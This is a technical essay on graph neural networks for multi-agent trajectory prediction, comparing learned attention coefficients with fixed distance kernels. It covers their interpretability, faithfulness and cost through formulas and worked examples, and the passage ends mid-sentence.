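# Attention weights and geometric kernels in graph neural networks for interacting agents: which explains more, and at what cost

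## How graph networks weigh neighbouring agents, and what is claimed about the weights

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them. The network represents each node by a list of numbers, called its features, and updates that list by combining it with information from linked nodes. Researchers use these networks to predict or control groups of moving agents, such as pedestrians, vehicles or robots. Each agent is a node, and the agents linked to it are its neighbours.

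Graph networks suit crowds because the number of people nearby keeps changing, and a graph network runs the same computation for three neighbours or thirty. An ordinary feedforward network takes an input of fixed size, so a designer would have to pad the input or leave people out, as *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. The designer of a graph network still has to decide how much each neighbour counts. A plain average weights all neighbours equally, but someone about to cross a pedestrian's path presumably matters more than someone walking away on the far side of the square.

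Graph networks commonly set the weight of each neighbouring agent in one of two ways. With attention, the network learns from data how to compute the weights. With a geometric kernel, the designer chooses a formula for them before training, usually based on distance. People who use kernels say that their weights are interpretable, and that attention is hard to explain and takes a lot of computation to train. People who use attention often present its weights as a way to see what the model is doing.

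### One round of updating

*Social Attention* (2017), an early model of this type, represents each person in a crowd as a node. Spatial links connect pairs of people at the same moment, and temporal links connect each person's node at one moment to their node at the next. Each node's initial features are the person's position.

In their survey of attention-based graph networks, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) split a round of updating into two operations. The network first aggregates what arrives from the neighbours, then combines the result with what the node already holds. If an agent counts among its own neighbours, as it does in most of these models, both operations fit on one line:

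$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} w_{ij}\, W h_j\Big)$$

Here $h_j$ holds the features of agent $j$, and $W$ is a matrix that the network learns in training. The product $W h_j$ is the message that $j$ passes to $i$, and the weight $w_{ij}$ scales it. The sum runs over the neighbours $N(i)$, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After one round, agent $i$'s features include information about its neighbours, and after two rounds they also include information about its neighbours' neighbours. Another part of the network then turns the features into a predicted path or an action.

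Attention and kernels differ only in where $w_{ij}$ comes from. Both leave $W$, and everything after the sum, to training.

### Weights that the network learns

The graph attention network, or GAT, comes from *Graph Attention Networks* (2017), by Petar Veličković and colleagues. It computes the weight in two steps and then uses it in the sum:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[\,W h_i \,\|\, W h_j\,]\big)$$

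$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j\Big)$$

The first line gives a raw score for the pair. The network places the transformed features of $i$ and $j$ end to end (the symbol $\|$), multiplies them by a learned vector $a$ and adds up the result. LeakyReLU leaves a positive score alone and shrinks a negative one. The second line begins with a softmax, which turns the scores into attention coefficients, positive numbers that sum to one over the agent's neighbours. The network then computes the weighted sum of messages as before, with $\alpha_{ij}$ in place of $w_{ij}$.

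Many networks run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. Each neighbour then has several coefficients, so getting a single figure requires averaging them or picking one. A later variant, GATv2, changes the score so that different agents can rank the same neighbours differently.

### Weights that come from a formula

The best-known kernel model for pedestrians is by Mohamed, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Social-STGCNN*. Its weight is one over the distance between two people:

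$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert}$$

where $p_i$ is the position of person $i$. If two people stand at exactly the same point, the weight is zero, because the designers treat them as one person. The weights for all pairs form the weighted adjacency matrix, which Mohamed and colleagues describe as prior knowledge about the social relations between pedestrians.

Before the network uses this matrix it adds a link of weight 1 from each person to themselves and rescales every entry. Writing $\hat a_{ij}$ for the weights with the self-link included, and $\lambda_i$ for the sum of all the weights in person $i$'s row, the layer is

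$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \frac{\hat a_{ij}}{\sqrt{\lambda_i \lambda_j}}\, W h_j\Big)$$

No learned number appears in the fraction.

Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado (2024), in *Geometric Graph Neural Network Modeling of Human Interactions in Crowded Environments*, keep this architecture and try an exponential, $\exp(-\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert)$, as well as the inverse distance. They also add rules based on field of view and direction of motion to decide which agents count as neighbours.

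Kernels can include more than distance. *Social Graph Mamba* (Nguyen and Liu, 2026) defines the weight as the sum of three terms, for closeness, walking in the same direction, and an approaching collision. With the paper's constants, a companion walking alongside at 2 metres gets about 0.14 for closeness and 0.5 for direction, a total of 0.64. A stranger at 2 metres who is closing head-on at 2 metres per second gets the same 0.14 for closeness, nothing for direction and about 2 for the collision. The stranger's weight is more than three times the companion's, and anyone with the formula can work out why.

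Some models use both methods. *MAVEN-T* (2026), a traffic predictor, starts from a distance kernel that falls to zero at 50 metres and then applies two layers of GATv2 attention.

### Three neighbours at 1, 2 and 4 metres

Suppose a pedestrian has three neighbours, at 1, 2 and 4 metres. Inverse distance gives them raw weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Exponential decay gives raw weights of 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, and dividing by their sum gives 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (which add up to slightly more than one because of rounding). Both formulas give the nearest person the most weight, but inverse distance gives the farthest person about four times as much weight as exponential decay does.

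Dividing by the sum is a simplification that makes the two kernels easy to compare. In the actual rescaling in Social-STGCNN, the weight also depends on how crowded the neighbour's surroundings are, through $\lambda_j$. If the three neighbours stand in a line on the same side of the pedestrian, the layer gives them weights of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.10, and gives the pedestrian's own features 0.36. The farthest neighbour gets slightly more weight than inverse distance alone would suggest, because fewer people stand close to it. These weights can still be calculated by hand before any training.

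Nobody can do the same for attention, because the coefficients depend on $a$ and $W$, which start as random numbers and take their final values only in training. In a toy version, the score is $-\theta$ times the distance, where $\theta$ is one learned number. If training ends at $\theta = 1$, the softmax reproduces exponential decay exactly. If it ends at 0, all three neighbours get equal weight, and if it ends at −1, the farthest neighbour gets the most weight.

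| Neighbour | Inverse distance | Exponential decay (same as θ = 1) | Learned score, θ = 0 | Learned score, θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 2 m | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 m | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

A real GAT has many such numbers, and its scores can depend on more than distance. In Social-BiGAT, a pedestrian model from 2019, the graph's input features come from a recurrent network that has processed each person's path, so two scenes with identical distances can produce different coefficients. After training, anyone can run the model on a scene and print every coefficient.

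The toy case also shows that the two methods are similar in form. Exponential decay normalised over the neighbours is a softmax with negative distance as the score. *Attentional-GCNN* (2020) computes its weights by a softmax over relative distances and calls the result attention, although the ranking comes from a fixed assumption about nearness. So a paper with "attention" in its title does not necessarily use learned weights. Below, "attention" means weights with learned scores.

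### Who says what about explainability and cost

Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado write that attention mechanisms show a "lack of explainability and a substantial increase in training time and learnable parameters". They are referring to two pedestrian models, Social-BiGAT and STGAT. *STGAT* (Huang et al., 2019) applies graph attention at each time step and adds a recurrent network to track how the interactions change. Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado say that Social-STGCNN overcomes these shortcomings by using a kernel, which they call more interpretable and computationally efficient.

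They give no citation or measurement to support the complaint. They report the size and prediction speed of their own model, but no training times for any model.

The Social-STGCNN paper does not supply the missing evidence either. Mohamed and colleagues object to heavy computation in training and to features that are hard to interpret, but they attribute these problems to components other than attention. They say that recurrent networks are parameter inefficient and take a lot of computation to train, and that pooling, an older method, is hard to interpret because it merges those networks' internal states, whose physical meaning is obscure. Their main criticism of Social-BiGAT is that it does not make the most of its graph. Their speed comparison covers four earlier models, none of them a graph attention network. It looks as though criticism of recurrence and pooling became criticism of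 attention somewhere between the two papers. Since STGAT and Social-BiGAT contain recurrent networks as well as attention, the slowness or size of such a model is not by itself evidence against attention.

Nguyen and Liu object that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of agents, which becomes a bottleneck in dense crowds. This is true when every agent attends to every other, but computing the distances between all pairs of agents scales the same way. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer models that limit the number of links, however they compute the weights. Veličković and colleagues say that a GAT needs about as much computation as a graph convolutional network, the fixed-weight family to which Social-STGCNN belongs.

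*Graph Attention Networks* made the original, modest claim that analysing the learned attention weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability". Later papers claim more. *GraphTCN* (2020) visualises its coefficients on pedestrian scenes and concludes that the model captures the relative importance of a person's neighbours. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) states that the coefficients encode each neighbour's relative contribution, and *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* equates the coefficient with social influence. Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2022) call the weights in *CRAT-Pred*, their model of vehicle motion, "a measurable interaction score".

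*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025), a broad review of the field, counts edges, weights and attention all as interpretable structure, without favouring kernels, and contrasts them with models that have no explicit graph. It adds that physical adjacency does not necessarily imply social influence, which is the usual reason for learning the weights.

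### Three questions inside "explainable"

The two sides mostly talk past each other, because "explainable" can mean at least three things here:

1. Can a person read the weighting rule?
2. Does the weight match what the trained model relies on?
3. Does the weight match what influences the real agent?

A kernel's rule is easy to read, as the 1, 2 and 4 metre example shows. Someone who has never seen the model can state the rule in a sentence and predict the weights for a new scene. A GAT's rule is hard to read. A person can print $a$ and $W$, but can't summarise those few hundred learned numbers in a sentence such as "closer people count more".

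A kernel weight does not automatically show what the trained model relies on any better than an attention weight does. The model learns both the messages that the weights multiply and the layers that turn their sum into a prediction. The nearest neighbour's weight can therefore stay at 0.57 even if training has made its message nearly irrelevant to the predicted path.

The third question is about the people and vehicles themselves, so inspecting the model alone cannot answer it. Suppose a pedestrian is following a friend 4 metres ahead while a stranger walks 1 metre to the side. A model might put its weight on the stranger and rely on the stranger for its prediction. The weight would then correctly show what the model relies on, but not whom the pedestrian is following. This is difficult to check with ordinary recordings because, as Finet and colleagues note, datasets rarely include annotations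 of interactions. They record where people went, but not who affected whom.

Besides visualising the attention weights, Schmidt and colleagues kept only the vehicles with the highest weights and trained a separate network on those. It predicted the target vehicle better than when they kept the nearest vehicles. This is decent evidence that attention picked out vehicles that carry information about the target's future. It is weaker evidence that those vehicles influence the target, because two cars that brake for the same red light are informative about each other even if neither affects the other. The test also does not show how far the original model relied on its own weights, because a different network made the predictions.

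### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two terms that are standard in research on language models. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. The second of the three questions above is about faithfulness. None of them is about plausibility, which describes how people react to an explanation, since people can find a false explanation convincing.

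Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it with confidence. An engineer working out why a robot cut across someone's path is in a similar, less dramatic position. A sensible-looking picture of the weights could send the engineer to the wrong part of the system.

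Jacovi and Goldberg draw two practical conclusions that apply to neighbour weights. First, people's opinion of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Second, a design described as inherently interpretable still needs testing, because that description is a claim until somebody verifies it. They were writing partly about attention, but the warning applies equally to kernels.

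Much of the evidence on both sides is about whether the weights look plausible. *GraphTCN* reports that a stationary pedestrian and people far away receive small coefficients, which is persuasive mainly because most readers would expect it. Kernel designers also appeal to intuition, but they do not always agree. Mohamed and colleagues argue against using plain distance as the weight because it would give the largest numbers to the people farthest away. *Unified Spatial-Temporal Edge-Enhanced Graph Networks for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses plain distance on its links and calls it a more intuitive representation of pedestrian interactions. Both choices may work well, since the two networks process their links differently, but intuition is weak evidence for either if it can be used to support both a formula and its inverse.

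Another reason faithfulness is harder to establish than plausibility is that, outside artificial tasks, there is rarely a known correct explanation to check against, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They prefer to ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. It seems right to judge neighbour weights the same way.

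### The pedestrian task and its error measures

Most of the accuracy figures in this dispute come from one benchmark, ETH-UCY, which Finet and colleagues find to be the most cited in the field. It consists of recordings from raised cameras at five outdoor scenes (ETH, HOTEL, UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2). Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado report 1,536 pedestrians, while Finet and colleagues count 2,206 in 54.5 minutes of recording. A frame contains about 15 people on average and 75 at most.

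The data give each person's position every 0.4 seconds. A model receives 8 frames (3.2 seconds of walking) and predicts the next 12 (4.8 seconds). Researchers usually train on four scenes and test on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested on every scene.

Two measures score the predictions. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true position, averaged over all $N$ pedestrians and all $T$ predicted frames. Final displacement error (FDE) uses the last frame only:

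$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{N T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat p_t^{\,n} - p_t^{\,n} \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \hat p_T^{\,n} - p_T^{\,n} \rVert$$

Here $\hat p$ is the predicted position, $p$ the true one, and $T = 12$. Both errors are in metres, and lower is better. If a prediction is off by 0.1 metres in the first frame, 0.2 in the second, and so on up to 1.2 in the twelfth, its ADE is 0.65 and its FDE is 1.2.

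Many of these models, including Social-STGCNN, predict a probability distribution over paths instead of a single path. Researchers usually draw 20 samples from the distribution and score only the one closest to what the person actually did. This scoring is generous, because a robot has to act without knowing which of the 20 will turn out to be right, and a model can improve its score by spreading its guesses widely.

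Neither formula contains a neighbour weight. A model could reach a low ADE by extending each person's recent motion and using almost no information about the people nearby, particularly in a scene where most people walk straight ahead. Its weights, learned or fixed, would look just as informative as those of a model whose predictions depended on them.

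## What an attention coefficient can and cannot mean, from the formula

Each attention coefficient directly multiplies a neighbour's message, so how much that neighbour changes the result depends on both the coefficient and what the message contains. This part of what the coefficients mean follows from the layer's equation alone, whereas prediction errors cannot show whether they mean anything. *Forecasting Equity Correlations with Hybrid Transformer Graph Neural Network* (2026), which models stocks, makes the usual argument for trusting the coefficients, that an analyst can read them as relative influence because they act directly on the neighbours' features. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) calls that reading contested.

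### Removing one neighbour

Take one agent and one layer with a single head. Let $m_j$ be the message from neighbour $j$ (the $W h_j$ of the earlier formulas), $w_j$ its weight, and $z$ the weighted sum before the non-linear function $\sigma$:

$$z = \sum_j w_j m_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Suppose neighbour $j$ leaves the scene. The softmax shares out the missing weight among the others in proportion, which amounts to dividing each remaining weight by $1 - w_j$. The new sum is $(z - w_j m_j)/(1 - w_j)$, and subtracting the old one gives

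$$z_{\text{without } j} - z = \frac{w_j}{1 - w_j}\,(z - m_j)$$

Removing a neighbour shifts the weighted sum $z$ by an amount that depends on both the neighbour's weight and how far its message lies from $z$. If the message equals $z$, removing the neighbour does not change the sum, even if its weight is 0.9.

Here is a case with three neighbours whose messages are single numbers. With all three present, the output is 1.40.

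| Neighbour | Weight | Message | Output without it | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.45 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

C has less than a quarter of A's weight, but removing C shifts the output more. For example, A and B might be two people walking in the same direction while C cuts across.

Removing neighbours one at a time can also mislead. A and B send the same message, so when only one is removed, the other still supplies it. Removing both raises the output by 3.60, from 1.40 to 5. Their combined weight of 0.90 is a better guide to that change than the two separate removals are.

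The identity holds for any weights that sum to one, whether they are attention coefficients or a distance kernel divided by its sum, such as the 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 in the earlier example. The same caution therefore applies to kernel weights. For Social-STGCNN the identity is only approximate, because the rescaled weights need not sum to one. With either kind of weight, the shift is only in $z$, and later layers may amplify or discard it.

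### Nudging one neighbour

An engineer needs a derivative to find what would happen if a neighbour walked slightly faster, rather than if the neighbour were absent. With fixed weights, a small change in the features $h_k$ of neighbour $k$ changes the output by $w_k W$ times that change. With attention, it can also change the weights, because the neighbour's score depends on the same features.

Write $\alpha_k$ for the attention coefficient and $g_k$ for the gradient of neighbour $k$'s score with respect to its own features. When the score of $k$ rises by a small amount, the softmax raises $\alpha_k$ at the rate $\alpha_k(1-\alpha_k)$ and lowers each other coefficient $\alpha_j$ at the rate $\alpha_j \alpha_k$. Adding up these effects gives, for any neighbour other than the agent itself,

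$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_k} = \alpha_k W + \alpha_k\,(m_k - z)\,g_k^{\top}$$

People who read coefficients as influence are thinking of the first term. The second term comes from reallocating weight, and it is large when the neighbour's message is unusual.

The second term can even reverse the sign of the effect. A GAT with one feature per agent and $W = 1$ produces the weights in the table if its score falls by 0.376 for each unit that the feature rises. In this GAT, raising C's feature slightly lowers the output by about 0.035 times as much, even though C's coefficient is 0.10, because the second term is $0.10 \times 3.6 \times (-0.376)$, or about −0.135. For A, the coefficient is 0.45 and the total effect is 0.52.

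A distance kernel has the same kind of extra term whenever a neighbour moves, because position determines the weight. Unlike with attention, anyone can work out $g_k$ for a kernel before training.

### What a small coefficient does show

The removal formula has a second form. Since $z$ is a mixture of $m_j$ and the weighted average of the other messages, the shift also equals

$$w_j\,(z_{\text{without } j} - m_j)$$

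Removing neighbour $j$ shifts the output by at most $w_j$ times the largest gap between any two messages. If the weight is 0.01 and no two messages are more than 4 apart, the shift is at most 0.04. Both terms of the derivative also contain $\alpha_k$.

Within one layer, a near-zero coefficient implies little influence through that link, unless the neighbour's message is very different from the others or the score is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Because a high coefficient does not guarantee a large influence, a plot of the coefficients is more useful for ruling neighbours out than for ranking the rest. A neighbour is ruled out only for the current scene, since a distant stranger who turns towards the pedestrian may gain weight quickly.

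### Softmax has no way to say "none of them"

Softmax is the most common way to turn scores into coefficients, as Sun and colleagues note. The coefficients always sum to one. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change them, so three neighbours who all matter greatly can receive the same coefficients as three who don't matter at all. A lone neighbour gets a coefficient of 1 even if it is on the far side of the square.

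Coefficients are also hard to compare between agents. A value of 0.2 is above average among ten neighbours and below average among three. Because the output is an average, it does not preserve the number of neighbours. *Flow-Attentional Graph Neural Networks* (2025) shows that standard graph attention cannot distinguish neighbourhoods whose features have the same distribution. For example, without a self-link, $z$ is the same whether one person approaches or ten people with identical features do.

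With a self-link, the agent's own coefficient is one minus the total for its neighbours, and that total can fall towards zero. The total also depends on the number of neighbours. If all scores are equal, one neighbour gets 0.50, while ten together get 0.91. *GATE* (Mustafa and Burkholz, 2024) uses the self-coefficient to measure how much a network draws on an agent's neighbours. A value of 1 means that the layer ignores the neighbours, and 0 means that it ignores the agent's own features. Anyone reading a published plot of coefficients therefore needs to know whether the model had self-links and whether the plot includes them.

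The self-link has drawbacks of its own. In *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures*, Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2023) consider a car whose future depends equally on its own motion and on one other vehicle. The two should get equal coefficients, but this may be hard to learn because their features differ. They also point out that one matrix transforms all the messages, so the layer can only average them. It cannot subtract the car's position from the other vehicle's, although distance and relative speed often matter most in traffic.

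Their remedy is to take the car out of the softmax and give its features a separate matrix, which makes subtraction possible. The drawback is that, by the formula, the other vehicles' coefficients must again sum to one. The network can still shrink those vehicles' messages, but the coefficients would not show it.

### Why the original GAT cannot express "nearest to me"

The original GAT has a stricter limit, which Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* The learned vector $a$ multiplies the features of $i$ and $j$ placed end to end, so it splits into a half for each:

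$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^{\top} W h_i + a_2^{\top} W h_j\big)$$

The first term is the same for all of agent $i$'s neighbours. Only the second term, denoted $s_j$, can differ between them, and it does not depend on $i$. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so every agent ranks its neighbours by $s_j$, and any two agents with the same neighbours rank them identically. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

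The agent's own features affect only how much the coefficients differ. Suppose three neighbours have $s_j$ values of 2, 1 and 0. If the agent's own term is 1, their coefficients are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If it is −3, all three scores are negative, so LeakyReLU shrinks them (here to a fifth), and the coefficients are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

Because of this limit, a GAT head whose features are each person's own position cannot rank the nearest person first for every pedestrian in a crowd. If two pedestrians stand at opposite ends of a 10-metre line, each with another person 1 metre away, each pedestrian should rank the nearby person first. But the head gives each of those two people a single value of $s_j$, so both pedestrians rank the same person first and one ranking is wrong. An inverse-distance kernel ranks them correctly for both pedestrians without training. The limit disappears if the designer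 supplies relative positions for each pair, because the inputs for the same neighbour then differ between pedestrians.

Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado criticise two models, and Brody and colleagues list one of them, Social-BiGAT, among those that adopted the original design. A complaint about the coefficients of early pedestrian models may therefore apply to that design's scoring function and not to attention in general.

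GATv2 repairs the problem by changing the order of operations:

$$e_{ij} = a^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[\,h_i \,\|\, h_j\,]\big)$$

GATv2 applies the LeakyReLU before it adds everything up into one score, so the features of $i$ can change how those of $j$ count. For people on a line, two hidden units are enough to compute the distance exactly. One computes $p_i - p_j$ and the other $p_j - p_i$. With a slope of 0.2 for negative values, the two LeakyReLU outputs sum to 0.8 times the distance. If both entries of $a$ are −1.25, the score is minus the distance, and the softmax reproduces the exponential kernel. In the plane, GATv2 needs more units and only approximates the distance.

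This construction needs $W$ to apply different weights to the two agents' features. Brody and colleagues used the same weights for both agents in their experiments, so that GATv2 would have no more parameters than GAT. With raw positions as features, the score then depends only on the sum of the two positions, and again cannot express "nearest to me". The default version in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, avoids this by using separate matrices for the two agents.

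Brody and colleagues compared single-head GAT and GATv2 models on a lookup task in which every querying node needs a different neighbour. GAT could not fit even the training data, while GATv2 scored 100% on new data. However, GATv2's formula guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, and Neumeier and colleagues describe conditions under which training fails to find them.

### Whether a GAT can learn to ignore its neighbours

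If a node has a self-link, a GAT can in principle give the node's neighbours almost no weight, but the theoretical work suggests that training often fails to find parameters that do this.

*Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) studies random graphs with two classes of node. Each node's features are its class average plus noise, and the probability of a link between two nodes depends on whether they share a class. The network must predict each node's class. When same-class links are more common, good attention would keep those links and drop the rest.

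If the class averages are far apart compared with the noise, a suitable attention function can distinguish links between classes from links within them almost perfectly. But a simple classifier that looks only at each node's own features also makes no mistakes in that case, so the graph is unnecessary. If the averages are close together, every attention function misclassifies a fixed share of the links between classes. This share is at least about 5% when each average lies one standard deviation from the midpoint. When the averages are close, most coefficients of the original GAT also stay within a constant factor of the equal weights used in a plain average.

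*On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features* (2022) finds the same pattern when attention uses features of the links. Attention can separate useful links from useless ones when these features are clean, but most coefficients are roughly equal when they are noisy. Cameras measure relative position well, but it is a clean link feature in this sense only if it shows which neighbours matter.

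Attention can also do worse than plain averaging. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of noise. Structure noise is $(p+q)/(p-q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of a link within and between classes. Feature noise is the standard deviation of a node's feature divided by half the distance between the class averages. Attention helps when structure noise is larger than feature noise, and plain averaging is better when it is smaller. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, structure noise is 1.5, so attention helps when feature noise is 0.5 and hurts when it is 2. Intuitively, weights computed from unreliable features will often favour the wrong neighbours.

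These theorems describe classification in graphs whose number of nodes grows without limit. A frame of ETH-UCY contains about 15 people, so the thresholds don't carry over to crowds. The warning about near-equal coefficients probably still applies. Such coefficients can mean that the neighbours matter equally, or just that their features don't distinguish them.

Fountoulakis and colleagues also prove that, even when the graph is useless, an attention layer with some choice of parameters classifies nodes at least as well as the best classifier that uses only each node's own features. But in the proof they multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows faster than the number of nodes, and there are reasons to doubt that training would produce parameters that large.

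One reason is a conservation law that Mustafa, Bojchevski and Burkholz (2023) derive in *Are GATs Out of Balance?* For each hidden unit $u$ in any layer $l$ but the last, training in very small steps keeps this quantity constant:

$$\lVert W^{l}_{u,:} \rVert^2 - (a^{l}_u)^2 - \lVert W^{l+1}_{:,u} \rVert^2$$

The first term measures the unit's incoming weights, and the last measures its outgoing weights. An attention parameter $a_u$ can become large only if the incoming weights grow or the outgoing weights shrink, and the scale of the network's outputs limits both.

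Mustafa and Burkholz argue that switching off neighbours requires such large parameters. Suppose nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked but should ignore each other. Any single hidden unit that lowers $j$'s weight for $i$, relative to $i$'s own, raises $i$'s weight for $j$, so the network needs many units with large attention parameters to lower both weights at once. They offer this as an intuitive derivation, not a full proof, and it also covers GATv2.

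Their experiment supports this. They took the citation links between the scientific papers in Cora and gave each node a random label from seven classes. They then put that label in the node's own features, so a graph neural network could score 100% by ignoring all the neighbours.

| Layers | GATv2, test accuracy | GATE, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 32.1% | 99.9% |

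GATE, their modified network, has one attention vector for the self-link and another for the neighbours. The good result for one-layer GATv2 fits the theory, because the conservation law does not constrain the last layer.

The problem is smaller in networks that give a node's own features another route to the output. On *roman-empire*, a benchmark where linked nodes mostly belong to different classes, Mustafa and Burkholz report 26.1% accuracy for a basic GATv2 and 65.1% for a network that ignores the links. A GAT reaches 80.9% in a standard set-up with additions such as skip connections, which carry features past a layer unchanged.

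This makes moderate coefficients weaker evidence in a network with two or more attention layers. A coefficient of 0.1 on a distant stranger may mean that the stranger's motion helps the prediction, or that training could not push the coefficient any lower.

### Several heads and several layers

The removal identity holds for each head separately, with that head's own coefficients and messages. Averaging the coefficients over heads, as the stock-market model does, ignores the messages and can rank neighbours in the wrong order of influence. Suppose an agent has two neighbours, D and E. In one head their coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1, but their messages are identical, so removing either changes nothing. In the other head their coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7 and their messages are 0 and 4, so removing D shifts the head's output by 1.2 and removing E shifts it by 2.8. The average coefficients are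 0.6 for D and 0.4 for E, so D ranks higher even though removing E has the larger effect.

Extra heads also partly relax the fixed ranking of the original GAT. Each head still ranks the neighbours in the same order for every agent, but different heads can have different orders. Each agent's features also control how concentrated each head's weights are, so the combined result can vary between agents. On the lookup task, a GAT with eight heads fitted the training data but did poorly on new data.

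A network with several layers uses the same link more than once. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces one link in a two-layer GAT, with a coefficient of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information sent over the link in the first layer reaches the final output through the target node's self-link, whose coefficient is 0.25, so the 0.9 shrinks to 0.225. The plain average of the link's two coefficients, 0.575, does not account for this. The paper's correction, GAtt, multiplies the coefficients along each path and adds the products, which gives 0.475.

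A near-zero coefficient between two pedestrians also doesn't rule out influence through a third. Suppose pedestrian F's coefficient for G is 0.01 in both layers. If H gives G a coefficient of 0.6 in the first layer, and F gives H a coefficient of 0.5 in the second, the indirect connection from G to F through H has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. F's predicted trajectory may then depend heavily on G, despite the low direct coefficients.

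## What distance and field-of-view kernels state, from the formula

A geometric kernel is written down before training starts, so anyone can check whether the formula does what its designer intended. The distance formulas of Mohamed and colleagues mostly do what their names suggest, but two of Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado's rules for deciding which agents count as neighbours don't work as intended in their printed form.

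### Five ways to fill the matrix

Mohamed and colleagues compared five kernels, and the table shows four of them, where $d$ is the distance between two people. The table also gives the weights that multiply the messages, after the full rescaling in Social-STGCNN, for the same line of people as before, a pedestrian with neighbours 1, 2 and 4 metres away on one side.

| Kernel | Raw weight | Own features | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m |
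|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | $d$ | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Inverse distance | $1/d$ | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Exponential decay (σ = 1) | $\exp(-d)/\sigma$ | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| All ones | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fifth kernel is $1/(d+\varepsilon)$, where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. It differs noticeably from inverse distance only when two people are almost at the same point. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, two people at the same point get a weight of 100, whereas the inverse-distance kernel gives them 0. The baseline kernel is all ones and uses no geometry.

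The exponential kernel is not quite a Gaussian radial basis function, although the paper calls it one. A Gaussian squares the distance and divides it by a constant inside the exponential, and that constant sets how far influence reaches. Here σ divides the whole exponential, so it scales every neighbour's weight equally, which changes how much the neighbours count against the pedestrian's own features but not how far influence reaches. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the pedestrian's own weight in the table from 0.66 to 0.16. The reach is fixed at one metre, meaning that each further metre divides the raw weight by about 2.7, because distance is measured in metres and not because of any fact about pedestrians.

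Inverse distance has the opposite problem. It falls so slowly that the small weights of a distant crowd can add up to a large total. Suppose 50 people stand evenly spaced on a circle 20 metres from a pedestrian. After rescaling, each gets a weight of about 0.013, but together they get 0.65, more than twice the 0.29 given to the pedestrian's own features. Under exponential decay, the whole crowd would get almost no weight.

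All five kernels also give a pair the same weight in both directions, so a person following a friend counts as much for the friend as the friend does for them. This is a strong assumption about people. Attention can give the two directions different coefficients.

### The case for fixing the rule in advance

A reader can find these properties with a calculator, and can object to them before anyone has spent time on training. That is the best argument for kernels. *Causal Adjacency Learning for Spatiotemporal Prediction Over Graphs* (2024) classes distance-based matrices as human prior knowledge. It describes correlation and attention as more adaptive but complains that the resulting matrices "mostly just memorize the pattern of the training data". That is a sweeping complaint, but a kernel is immune to it, since no number in the kernel comes from the data. (The layers around the kernel can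 still memorise.)

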